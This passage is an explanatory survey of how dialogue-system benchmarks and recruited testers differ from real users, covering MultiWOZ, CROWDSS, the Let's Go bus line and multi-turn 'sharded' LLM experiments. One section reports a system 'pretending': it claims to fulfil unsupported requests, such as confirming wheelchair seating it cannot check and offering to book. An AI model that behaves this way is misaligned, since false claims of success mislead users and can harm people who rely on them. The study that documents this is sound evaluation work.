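Search logs have the opposite weakness. The questions come from real needs, but each stands alone, even though many people search several times in a row. In a small Wizard-of-Oz study that de Vries and colleagues cite, 36% of questions to a database depended on what came before. In another, a customer asked for the largest disk under $40,000 and then asked, "The largest under $50 000?" A system could do well on Natural Questions without being able to interpret that second question.

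The critique gives no scores for models moved between SQuAD or Spider and Natural Questions, so its prediction that models trained on the invented questions would be much less useful to real users rests on how people wrote the questions. Advising, one of the benchmarks it lists, would allow a closer comparison because it contains both questions about university courses from a department's Facebook page and questions that students wrote on request about the same subject. Researchers could score several systems on each part and see whether their ranking changes.

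### Detailed scripts and vague scenarios

Participants can also have the same task but different instructions. MultiWOZ is a collection of 10,438 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other services, in which one participant played the customer and another the system. A program wrote the customer's instructions by filling in templates.

In one example, the customer's script is to book a cheap hotel with free parking and wifi for six people, for three nights from Tuesday, or for two nights if that booking fails. The customer in the recorded conversation follows the script, and the second attempt succeeds. The script contains no other alternatives, so the search can't take more than two attempts. Scripts with several bookings also have the customer finish each one before starting the next, so nobody reconsiders a restaurant after seeing the train times.

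The templates also affected the customers' language. The script said that the place "should be in the type of hotel", and the customer asked for one "that has cheap price range it should be in a type of hotel". Another customer wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues point out that most people would just say "Chinese restaurant".

Frommherz and Zarcone (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Ecologically-Valid Dialogue Data for German*, tried to reduce both effects with vaguer instructions. Their dataset, CROWDSS, contains 113 German conversations in which a driver asks an in-car assistant to find a restaurant and sometimes to book a table. They wrote ten scenarios by hand. In one, the driver came to love the local food on holidays in Brittany, and wants to take their girlfriend out tonight and bring their dachshund. The restaurant shouldn't be too expensive,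 but it doesn't have to be the cheapest. The participant has to work out that this means a mid-priced French restaurant that allows dogs, and put the request into words. If the assistant couldn't find a match, participants were free to decide what to do next.

Frommherz and Zarcone compared CROWDSS with 113 restaurant conversations of similar length from MultiWOZ. They measured how much the scenario determined what customers asked for (scripting) and the words they used (priming). In the table, a "detail" is, for example, the type of food or the booking time.

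| Measure | MultiWOZ sample | CROWDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Scripting: customers' details that were in the scenario | 95% | 75% |
| Scripting: changed details whose new value was in the scenario | 43 of 43 | 4 of 31 |
| Scripting: conversations with details in the scenario's order | 46 of 113 | 5 of 113 |
| Priming: scenario's content words that the customer reused | 51% | 15% |
| Priming: customers' details in exactly the scenario's words | 85% | 15% |

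The differences are large, and they confirm that the MultiWOZ examples in the 2020 critique weren't isolated cases. But some of the differences follow almost automatically from the design. A customer who has read "dachshund" but needs to ask whether dogs are allowed can't copy the scenario's word, and MultiWOZ scripts name the second choice, while CROWDSS scenarios often leave it open. It is more informative that a quarter of the details in CROWDSS came from the participants themselves, though something else may have prompted some of these choices. One participant, for example, asked for a restaurant in the north of town after seeing a map with that district's name on it.

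The 113 conversations are also not fully independent, because they grew out of only 30 opening messages, each of which the researchers gave to several people to continue. In both datasets, participants added one message at a time to a conversation that others had begun, so several people could play the customer in a single conversation. CROWDSS participants also typed what they would have said aloud in a car.

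More importantly, low overlap with a scenario doesn't show that participants resemble real drivers. Frommherz and Zarcone show that their participants had more freedom, but they have no recordings of drivers who actually wanted dinner. They also didn't test whether any system performs differently on CROWDSS than on MultiWOZ. The results are a good reason to write vaguer instructions, which takes little effort, but they don't show how much a MultiWOZ score would mislead a restaurant.

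### Whether observers and simulated dialogues predict participants' ratings

Datasets can also differ in who judges the conversations. In *Predicting Ratings of Real Dialogue Participants from Artificial Data*, Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had 18 people give commands to a smart-home assistant played by a hidden human operator. The participants were given tasks, such as setting the bedroom light to turn on in 15 minutes, and in some conversations the operator deliberately misunderstood them. After each task, they rated the assistant from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Crowd workers then read the conversations and rated the assistant on the same qualities.

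The two groups agreed only weakly across the 186 conversations. The correlation was highest for overall quality, at 0.43, and lowest for naturalness, at 0.20. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since only one participant rated each conversation. Still, even for overall quality, the observers' ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in the participants' ratings, so a developer shouldn't assume that people who read a transcript will judge the conversation as the user did.

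The researchers also generated conversations between a simulated user and a program that played the assistant, and had crowd workers rate 72 of these. They then fitted formulas that predict a rating from three yes-or-no features: whether the assistant was chatty, whether it spelled out what it had done, and whether it misunderstood. For overall quality, the formula based on participants' ratings was

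5.8 + 0.4 × chatty + 0.3 × explicit − 2.0 × misunderstood.

The formula from the simulated conversations was almost the same, with a starting point of 5.8 and a penalty of 2.0 for a misunderstanding. Observers of the human conversations were harsher in general but more forgiving of errors, with a starting point of 4.8 and a penalty of 0.9. Georgila and colleagues used each formula to predict participants' ratings of 48 conversations they had set aside. The table gives the typical prediction error in points (the root mean square error).

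| Quality | Human dialogues, rated by participants | Simulated dialogues, rated by observers | Human dialogues, rated by observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.64 |
| Intelligence | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| Naturalness | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.86 |
| Friendliness | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| Personality | 1.19 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Enjoyment | 1.63 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Would recommend | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2.06 |

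They conclude that simulated dialogues could be enough to predict intelligence, naturalness and overall quality. This is encouraging for developers who can't afford many participants, but the evidence is thin. With only 48 test conversations, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. An error of more than 1.4 points is also large on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the formula from participants' own ratings did no better than that on overall quality. The participants didn't need the light to go on, so their ratings may differ from those of people at home.

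The formulas also show that a ranking can transfer even when the level of the ratings does not. Three yes-or-no features give eight versions of the assistant. The participants' and observers' formulas for overall quality rank all eight in the same order, and the formula from simulated dialogues differs only in having some ties. The rankings agree largely because misunderstandings outweigh everything else in all three formulas. A developer could have used any of the three to find the version people would like best, but the observers' formula would have underestimated that version's rating by about a point.

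## The same telephone system with recruited callers and real callers

Most of the dataset comparisons concern what people say. They can't show whether a working system serves paid participants better than it serves the people who need it. To find out, researchers have to give both groups the same system, and few academics run one that the public relies on.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University built Let's Go, a telephone line for bus times in Pittsburgh. Callers named a departure stop, a destination and a time, and the system read out a suitable bus. From March 2005 the local Port Authority offered it to people who rang in the evening or at night, when no staff were on duty. Previously, those callers had heard only a recording that told them to ring back during business hours. In *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006) objected that researchers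 usually tested "toy" systems on students with scenarios to follow. Let's Go took about 20,000 calls in its first year. Its makers then let other researchers run experiments on the line. In *Let's Go Lab*, Eskenazi, Black and colleagues advertised this service as the only platform of its kind to offer evaluation with real users.

The group had expected trouble and replaced an open-ended design with one that asked a single question at a time and confirmed every answer. Even so, in the first weeks the system met the caller's need in only 43.3% of the calls that Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005) checked for *Let's Go Public!*. Its word error rate (the number of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number spoken) was 68%, compared with 17% for the same recogniser with native speakers in more controlled conditions. People were now calling from the street, or from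 rooms with a loud television or a crying baby, and some talked to others in the room during the call.

### Recruited callers and the public

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared recruited callers with real callers on the line in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*. They first read 15 earlier studies to see how researchers usually ran such tests. Most had recruited students or colleagues, and only one had looked for likely users of the system.

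The researchers then ran a typical test of their own, with 39 native English speakers recruited from the University of Pittsburgh. The participants came to a laboratory and used a landline to ask about three assigned trips, shown with maps and pictures to avoid priming. This gave 102 usable dialogues, which the researchers compared with 200 calls that the public had made to the same version of the system over four days. Recruited callers succeeded in 80.7% of dialogues and the public in 67%.

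The recruited callers seemed more patient. Their calls had more turns, and they said more in each turn. Members of the public interrupted more often, asked for help more often and made more use of the telephone keys. They also spoke more slowly, perhaps because they were distracted or worried about missing a bus. Transcripts showed that 20% of the public's first utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% in the laboratory. In *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests*, Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen (2006) had already found large differences of this sort between tests of another bus-timetable system and 30 months of real use.

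The system asked for information and for confirmation about as often in both groups, and callers supplied information in a similar share of their turns. Ai and colleagues concluded that a simulated user built from laboratory calls might get the sequence of questions and answers roughly right, but would poorly predict problems such as interruptions.

Interruptions had already caused a failure on the live line. When Let's Go didn't understand something, it often said "Sorry, I didn't catch that" and then gave examples of what the caller could say. According to Raux and colleagues' 2006 paper, callers frequently cut in right after the apology and never heard the examples. The group removed the apology, shortened the prompts and added more specific advice, such as asking the caller to speak in short sentences. The share of successful recovery attempts rose from 19.8% to 24.1%. Recruited callers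 who waited for each prompt to end would probably not have exposed this fault.

### What the gap of 14 points measures

If we treat all the calls as independent, the gap in success is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance), so it is unlikely to be pure luck. But it doesn't isolate the effect of having a real need, because the two groups also asked for different things. Many members of the public already knew their route and began by giving its number, while the recruited callers often began with a place. One of the three assigned trips needed a change of buses, which the system couldn't handle, so the assigned trips may have been harder on average than real ones. If so, the gap understates the advantage of recruited callers.

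The definition of success was also loose. A program counted a call as successful if the system collected enough information to search its database and then reported a result, even if the result was wrong. When Raux and colleagues listened to a sample of earlier public calls, they found that only 79% of those counted as successful had really succeeded. At that rate, the public's 67% success rate would fall to about 53%. Ai and colleagues didn't report a similar check on the recruited callers, so we don't know whether the true gap was larger or smaller than the measured one.

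Some public calls may not have been serious attempts. In about 10% of calls during the first year, the caller hung up without taking a turn. Raux and colleagues left very short calls out of their statistics for this reason, but Ai and colleagues mention no such exclusion. If 20 of their 200 public calls ended this way, leaving them out would raise the public's success rate to 74% and cut the gap roughly in half.

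Even a serious caller may hang up because the bus has arrived, and the call is logged as a failure although the caller has lost little. Others gave up on a confused conversation and immediately rang again, so the same request could produce both a failed call and a successful one. A laboratory participant with an assigned trip isn't waiting for a bus and has little reason to call again.

### Three systems in the Spoken Dialog Challenge

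Ai and colleagues had only one system, so they couldn't test whether recruited callers would rank several systems correctly. The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010 made that test possible because four teams supplied systems for the Pittsburgh line. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) reported the results in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*.

In the first stage, called the control test, researchers from the participating laboratories called each system twice. A web page showed them their assigned trips, mostly in pictures. System 2, a graduate student's class project, had connection problems and a low success rate, so it did not advance to the next stage. The other three systems each answered real calls for 14 days in July and August 2010, in two-day blocks.

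People scored the calls this time. A call succeeded if the system gave the right bus times or correctly reported that there was no bus. The scorers were fairly generous and accepted a stop within 15 minutes' walk or a bus within an hour of the requested time. The table leaves out calls in which the caller never spoke. Standard errors, in percentage points, are in brackets.

| System | Success in control test | Success with real callers | Fall |
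|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% (5.0) | 60.3% (1.9) | 4.6 (5.3) |
| 3 | 89.4% (3.6) | 64.6% (2.3) | 24.8 (4.3) |
| 4 | 74.6% (4.8) | 71.9% (1.7) | 2.7 (5.1) |

To get the standard error of a fall, we square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. For system 3 this gives √(3.6² + 2.3²) ≈ 4.3 points, so its fall of 24.8 points is almost six times what chance would typically produce. The falls of systems 1 and 4 are smaller than their standard errors and could easily be chance.

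The order of systems 3 and 4 also reversed. System 3 led by 14.8 points in the control test (standard error 6.0), while system 4 led by 7.3 points with real callers (standard error 2.9). Each lead is about two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is probably genuine. If the Port Authority had chosen the winner of the control test, about seven more callers in a hundred would not have got a correct answer.

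The other two pairs of systems ranked in the same order with recruited and real callers. The challenge is good evidence that a test with recruited callers can pick the wrong system, but three pairs are too few to show how often that happens.

### Similar success rates with different failures

The kinds of failure differed even for the systems whose success rates barely changed. The next table, calculated from Black and colleagues' breakdown of the calls, shows each kind of failure as a share of all calls in which the caller spoke.

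| System and callers | No answer | Wrongly said there was no bus | Wrong bus times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, control test | 3.3% | 5.5% | 26.3% |
| 1, real callers | 18.5% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| 3, control test | 1.3% | 0% | 9.3% |
| 3, real callers | 14.0% | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 4, control test | 9.6% | 0% | 15.7% |
| 4, real callers | 11.0% | 11.0% | 6.0% |

System 4 is the clearest case. Its overall success was less than three points lower with real callers than in the control test, so the control score was a good estimate of overall performance. But with real callers, false statements that there was no bus were almost twice as common as wrong bus times, and they never occurred in the control test. A developer who used the control test to decide what to fix would have worked on wrong times and ignored these false statements.

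Black and colleagues don't explain the shift. Mishearing may be part of the cause, since a misheard stop or route number can produce a request for a trip that no bus makes. The "no answer" column also includes people who hung up for their own reasons, so system failures don't account for all of its increase.

### Speech recognition and the design of the questions

All three systems made more recognition errors with real callers than with recruited ones. System 3's word error rate rose the most, from 27.9% to 42.5%, while system 4's rose from 27.5% to 35.7% and system 1's from 38.4% to 43.8%. In all three systems, calls with more recognition errors were less likely to succeed. Raux and colleagues had found the same in 586 calls from March 2005, where the success rate fell almost linearly as the error rate rose.

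Systems 3 and 4 had misheard the researchers equally often, but they performed very differently with the public. Black and colleagues suspect this was because of how the systems asked their questions. System 4 always asked for one item at a time, and real callers gave it short answers, averaging 1.6 words per turn compared with 2.2 for system 3. System 3 gave callers more freedom and rarely asked them to confirm what it had heard, which made its calls the quickest, at 80 seconds against system 4's 126. People who work on dialogue systems may speak in a way that a recogniser can handle whatever the question, so system 3 could give them faster calls without more errors. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the figures.

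Recognition errors alone can't explain why calls fail. System 4's error rate rose by eight points with almost no loss of success. Raux and colleagues also listened to 102 calls to Let's Go and judged that about a fifth of the failures came mainly from bad timing, for example when the system mistook a cough or a murmur for an interruption and stopped talking. Noise could also make callers give up for reasons other than recognition errors, in which case part of the correlation between errors and failure isn't causal.

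Wrong assumptions about what callers wanted also caused some errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use* (Williams, 2011) describes AT&T's entry to the challenge, whose call counts match those of system 4. The system kept several guesses about what the caller had said and weighed them partly by how common each request was likely to be. This technique had made systems more robust in laboratory studies, but with real callers it improved accuracy only on routes and dates. Accuracy fell on times and on stops, where it dropped from 59.3% to 55.7%. The designers had assumed that all stops were equally popular. The airport had only one stop, so the system treated it as an unlikely request, although callers asked for it often. Programming bugs caused some of the other losses, so the result isn't a fair test of the technique.

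The control callers differed from the public in more than motive. Most were dialogue researchers, few knew Pittsburgh, and they usually called from quieter places, about trips someone else had chosen. Any of these differences could have helped system 3 more than system 4. A test with local people calling from the street about assigned trips would have separated the effect of motive from that of at least some of the other differences, but neither the challenge nor Ai and colleagues' study included one.

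### Voice agents in 2025 and 2026

The Pittsburgh systems are old, and their success rates don't show how well today's LLM-based voice agents work. Sound still affects performance, however. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which simulated callers with varied accents speak to an agent over background noise. According to the abstract of QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), a conference talk on the benchmark, the LLM GPT-5 completed 85% of the 278 tasks in text, while leading voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio. These results still come from simulated callers, who have no real need for the agent's help.

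No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a voice agent's success in tests with its success on live calls. *Beyond IVR* (2026) comes closest. It describes a customer-service design that handles more than 6,000 real calls a day, and a benchmark in which a simulated user talks to agents of the same design. An LLM graded the simulated conversations using the rubric that the company's clients use for quality checks. The average score was 84.37%, which the paper calls comparable to the scores of live conversations. That is mildly reassuring about the average score, but similar averages could hide different failures, as they did for system 4. The benchmark also runs in text, so it doesn't test speech recognition, which the live system needs and which often failed in Pittsburgh.

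Live calls come with no record of what the caller wanted, so a company that judges them by whether callers seem satisfied at the end may count some failed calls as successes. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the simulated caller reported that its goal was met in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed the benchmark's check of the result. Real customers may be better judges than a simulated one, but they too can hang up satisfied and learn later that, for example, their booking was not changed.

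Large experiments with real callers are feasible. *Voice AI in Firms* (Henkel, 2026) reports one that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with either a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. The experiment compared the agent with human recruiters but did not check the results against the agent's test scores. A company could repeat the Pittsburgh comparison with current systems by ranking two voice agents on a benchmark and then randomly assigning real callers to them.

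## Experiments that loosen the user's script or spread a request over several turns

The recruited callers in Pittsburgh differed from the public in several ways at once. Researchers have also run controlled experiments that keep the system the same and change one artificial feature of the test, either the script that tells participants what to ask for or the convention of putting a whole request into one message. These experiments can show whether a feature that benchmarks usually hold fixed has a large effect on the score, but they don't give a success rate for intended users.

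### Requests that the system can't handle

Participants in MultiWOZ followed scripts that had them request things the system could provide. Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*, argue that participants with such scripts behave like people who already know exactly what the system can do. Real customers don't know this, and may ask a booking system about guest reviews or a cancellation policy.

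Kim and colleagues recruited 20 employees of a technology company, all with some chatbot experience. Half, chosen at random, received "closed" goals from MultiWOZ, such as finding a guesthouse in the north with free parking and booking it for three people. The other half received "open" goals, which kept part of a MultiWOZ goal and added one or two requests that the system couldn't handle. An LLM suggested the additions, and the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. Both groups typed to GALAXY, a system trained on MultiWOZ that was then among the best on that benchmark.

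Each participant had five conversations, and one conversation in the whole study was lost to a technical fault. Of the 50 conversations with closed goals, 24 ended normally with no reported inconvenience, compared with only 4 of the 49 with open goals. The table gives the share of turns with each kind of error the researchers found.

| Error | Closed goals | Open goals |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
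| Contradiction of an earlier reply | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical reply | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Pretending | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Other | 2.9% | 2.7% |

"Pretending" means that the system acts as if it has fulfilled a request it can't handle, or answers a question it has no way to check. One participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama had seating for wheelchair users. The system had no such information, but it said yes and offered to book. The participant then asked for a table at seven that evening. If the answer was wrong, a real wheelchair user might not have found out until they arrived.

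Pretending accounts for about two thirds of the difference in error rates between the groups. Participants complained about other errors but not this one, presumably because it looked like success. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed it, as would a benchmark that contains only feasible requests.

The researchers put an unsupported request into every open goal, so the 8% of trouble-free conversations isn't an estimate of how GALAXY would do with real customers. If a fifth of customers made such requests and the rest resembled the closed-goal group, about 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 48% = 40% of conversations would be trouble-free. The open goals also left out some of the original details, so the experiment changed two things, although the jump in pretending suggests that the unsupported requests mattered more. Because the experiment tested only one system, it can't show whether such requests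 would change a ranking.

GALAXY is also older than today's prompted LLM systems. Kim and colleagues argue that LLMs connected to outside tools still have the problem, but they give only an example as support. Adding some impossible requests to an existing test would be an easy way to check. The MultiWOZ goals in *clem:todd* all came from conversations that ended in a booking, so that test was unlikely to reveal whether newer systems pretend to handle requests they can't fulfill.

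More than half of the closed-goal conversations went badly too, even though their goals came from the benchmark on which GALAXY did so well. Some participants weren't native English speakers, which may have contributed. But the participants were also replying to what the system had said, which the usual MultiWOZ scores don't cover.

### Why a correct history hides errors

People rarely put everything into one message. In 1983, Jaime Carbonell reported that people typing requests to a computer often used fragments and pronouns that made sense only in context, and argued that a usable system had to handle them. Bertomeu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2006 Wizard-of-Oz study of database questions.

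Scoring one turn at a time keeps such messages in the test, but every earlier reply in the recorded history is correct. A customer might ask for a cheap hotel with parking, then ask whether it has a family room, and finally ask the system to book it for Friday. If the tested system offers the Mill Hotel, which has no parking, "it" now means the Mill in a live conversation. The system may then answer the question about family rooms correctly and book the room, but the customer will have nowhere to park.

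In the recording, the first reply offered the Park Hotel, which does have parking. The tester marks the system's offer of the Mill as wrong, then puts the recorded offer of the Park into the history before asking for the second reply. The system answers correctly about the Park and books it, so it gets two marks out of three for a conversation that would have failed. The test also can't show whether the system would have noticed its mistake if the customer had mentioned driving there.

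The difference grows with conversation length. A system that gets 90% of replies right after a correct history, but never recovers from an error, would complete about 73% of three-turn conversations (0.9³) and 35% of ten-turn ones (0.9¹⁰). Another system with the same 90% accuracy might recover from most of its errors and complete nearly all of the conversations.

### Splitting a complete request

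To measure how much worse a system performs when a request is spread over several messages, researchers need to give it the same task in a single message too. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. An LLM proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them. The first shard states the overall aim, and together the shards contain the same information as the original instruction.

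One instruction is a school mathematics problem about a boy called Jay making snowballs for a fight with his sister. The table lists the pieces in the order they were written.

| Message | New information | What the model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question is how long Jay needs to get ready | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing yet, because there is no target |
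| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | He gains 20 − 8 = 12 an hour, so 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours |

Three hours is a reasonable answer after the fourth message, but the model has to discard it after the fifth. A model that adjusted it instead might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that Jay needs another 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours to replace them. Its answer of 4.2 hours would leave out the snowballs that melt during those extra 1.2 hours.

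A small LLM, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had access to all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, slightly reworded. It chose the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one the model under test had asked about. Nobody told the model under test that more information was coming. The researchers' software scored every full answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. The best answer counted, so a model could have up to five tries at Jay's problem but only one when it got the whole problem at once.

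In the main experiment, the model received the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces and presented as a bulleted list in one message, or the same pieces one at a time. The bulleted list tested whether splitting the instruction had itself lost information. The researchers tested 15 LLMs on about 600 instructions from six kinds of task, ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment.

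| Task | Original | List in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries of about 20 documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms (for example, from 90 to 55) when the pieces of a request came one at a time. When the pieces came together in a list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

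The models' ranking changed much less than their scores. If we average the six tasks for the 13 models that did all of them, no model moves more than two places between the original and the split version, and the rank correlation is about 0.95. A buyer who chose by the single-message average would also have got one of the best models for split requests. The ranking was less stable within individual tasks. In the one that involved calling other programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 with the original instructions and the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9. With split instructions, Llama led 45.5 to 36.3.

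### Lower ability or lower reliability

A model's average score can fall because it can no longer solve some instructions, or because it now solves many only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these causes with two measures for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores, roughly its best case. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th.

Suppose one model solves each instruction in six runs out of ten, while another always solves the same six instructions out of ten and never solves the other four. Both have an average score of 60. The first has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100 (100 − 0), while the second has an average aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0.

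Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71, while the 10th percentile fell from 70 to 20. The models could still do most of the tasks, but often failed on a given attempt. Reducing the randomness in word choice didn't fix this. Even at the lowest setting, unreliability in split conversations stayed around 30 points for the two models the researchers tried.

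Laban and colleagues advise users who get a poor result to start a new conversation and put all their requirements into the first message. This is sensible if users can tell that the result is poor, but someone who asked for a database query and got a plausible but wrong list of shops may see no reason to try again.

### The effect of a model's own earlier replies

Spreading a task over several messages doesn't always make it harder. When the researchers revealed a German document two sentences at a time and asked for a translation of everything so far, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well as when they got the whole document at once. New sentences hardly affect the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about the snowballs melting changes the whole answer.

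Laban and colleagues also tried adding a final message that repeated all the pieces of the instructions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% with split instructions, 76.6% with the repetition added, and 90.9% when it got the pieces as a list with no conversation before it. The repetition and the list contain the same information, so most of the remaining 14-point gap presumably comes from the earlier conversation. The models tended to offer a full answer too early, guess the missing details, and then build on their own guesses.

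Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. They replayed split conversations with the same user messages but replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", then had the model answer the final message again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, while 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures. In a smaller sample, filler of the same length as the original replies had nearly the same average effect, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

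Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because Li and colleagues sometimes got a different result when they repeated the same replay. The average gain was small, at 2.7 points out of 100, and the replacement made code worse. But the experiment shows that a model's score depends on which replies are in the history. A tester who supplies a history that the system didn't write can therefore get a score too high or too low.

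Deleting the model's earlier replies works in these experiments because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. But people also write messages like "add a column to that query", which can't be understood without the reply they refer to. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that deleting an agent's earlier turns cut its success to 0% on a benchmark where those turns held the only record of what it had looked up.

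### Whether splitting exaggerates the problem

In the ICLR conference version of their paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) call the experiment a stress test rather than a direct measurement of conversations with real users, but they think it probably understates the problem. The simulated user always states the aim in the first message, supplies every necessary detail by the end, and never misunderstands a term or gives up in frustration. The scoring is also generous, because an early lucky guess counts.

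But the split is artificial in ways that could make the test harder than real use. Few people would reveal one small fact per message. The original instructions were complete, and many users would type or paste in the whole problem. Laban and colleagues cite an earlier study of public chat logs that found minor and severe gaps in users' requests equally often, so a test in which every first message lacks most of the details isn't a representative sample of real requests.

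The researchers answered part of this objection by splitting 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with the whole instruction to 38 with two pieces and 19 with eight. Most of the loss came with the first split, so the tiny pieces aren't its main cause. However, the researchers chose instructions complicated enough to split into eight, so scores may fall less when a simple request is split in two.

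Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026) object that the simulated user is passive and never corrects a wrong assumption. If a model tells Jay that he needs three hours "assuming none of them melt", a person would probably say straight away that they do melt. Liu and colleagues think models can still do the task but misread what the user wants. In their experiment, a second LLM rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request before the model answered. This raised GPT-5.2's average on four tasks from 48.5% to 72.6%, which fits the finding that aptitude falls much less than reliability.

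Real users also change their minds during a conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added changes of mind to 414 of the split tasks. In one, a customer who is buying four bags suggests two instead. The correct total is still $300 if the customer then decides to stay with four, and $150 if the customer goes ahead with two. Across eight models, accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points compared with the ordinary split version when the user dropped the suggestion, and by 5.6 points when the user went ahead with it. Even two clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

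Some features of the simulated user make the test too hard and others make it too easy, and nobody has measured how they balance out. The balance depends on how often real users leave out details, notice a wrong assumption or change their minds. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) offers a way to describe some of this in a simulated user, by counting the pieces of the request it never mentions and checking whether it adds demands of its own. Until the balance is measured, the 39% is not a reliable estimate of what real users lose, or a reliable lower limit. It is still good evidence that LLMs have a weakness that tests can't reveal when they give the complete request in a single message.

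### Repeats with newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models released since GPT-5, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. Python tasks improved the most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%.

Chen and colleagues' results also vary greatly by task. The table compares two of their models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with GPT-4.1 from the original experiment. Each cell gives the score when the whole task was in one message, then the score when it was split over several turns.

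| Task | GPT-4.1 (Laban and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 → 72.6 | 96.0 → 93.0 | 97.0 → 88.0 |
| Database queries | 93.0 → 46.0 | 94.4 → 43.0 | 94.4 → 42.1 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 → 62.9 | 86.5 → 41.4 | 95.2 → 51.0 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 → 70.7 | 95.2 → 76.7 | 95.2 → 65.1 |

Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply, which is stricter than counting the best one, so the newer models may have improved more than the table suggests. Even under this rule, GPT-5.6 Luna has nearly closed the gap on Python. Claude Sonnet 5's Python result is more fragile, because the two clarifying messages that left the request unchanged cut its score from 88% to 58%.

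On the database tasks, five of the eight models, of very different sizes, scored between 42% and 43% on the split version, after scoring 92% to 99% on the whole task. If each model's own ability set the limit, we would expect more spread. Something in the split tasks or their scoring may be lowering all their scores in the same way, in which case better models wouldn't score much higher.

Differences in procedure can hide a trend. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original experiment but only 19 in Li and colleagues' repeat, which used the same kinds of task and also scored only the last reply. That 9-point difference for one model is larger than the 5-point improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, which lost 14 points in the repeat. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer, and within the repeat the loss shrank by about a quarter. Li and colleagues also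 found that the model with the best single-message score, Grok 4.5, didn't have the smallest loss.

Not every repeat shows an improvement. Liu and colleagues revealed the pieces in a fixed, logical order, so that no condition came before the thing it applied to. GPT-5.2 still fell from about 91% to 48.5% on four tasks, and its score on Python more than halved. (The paper gives the first average as 92.7%, but the four scores behind it average 91.1%.)

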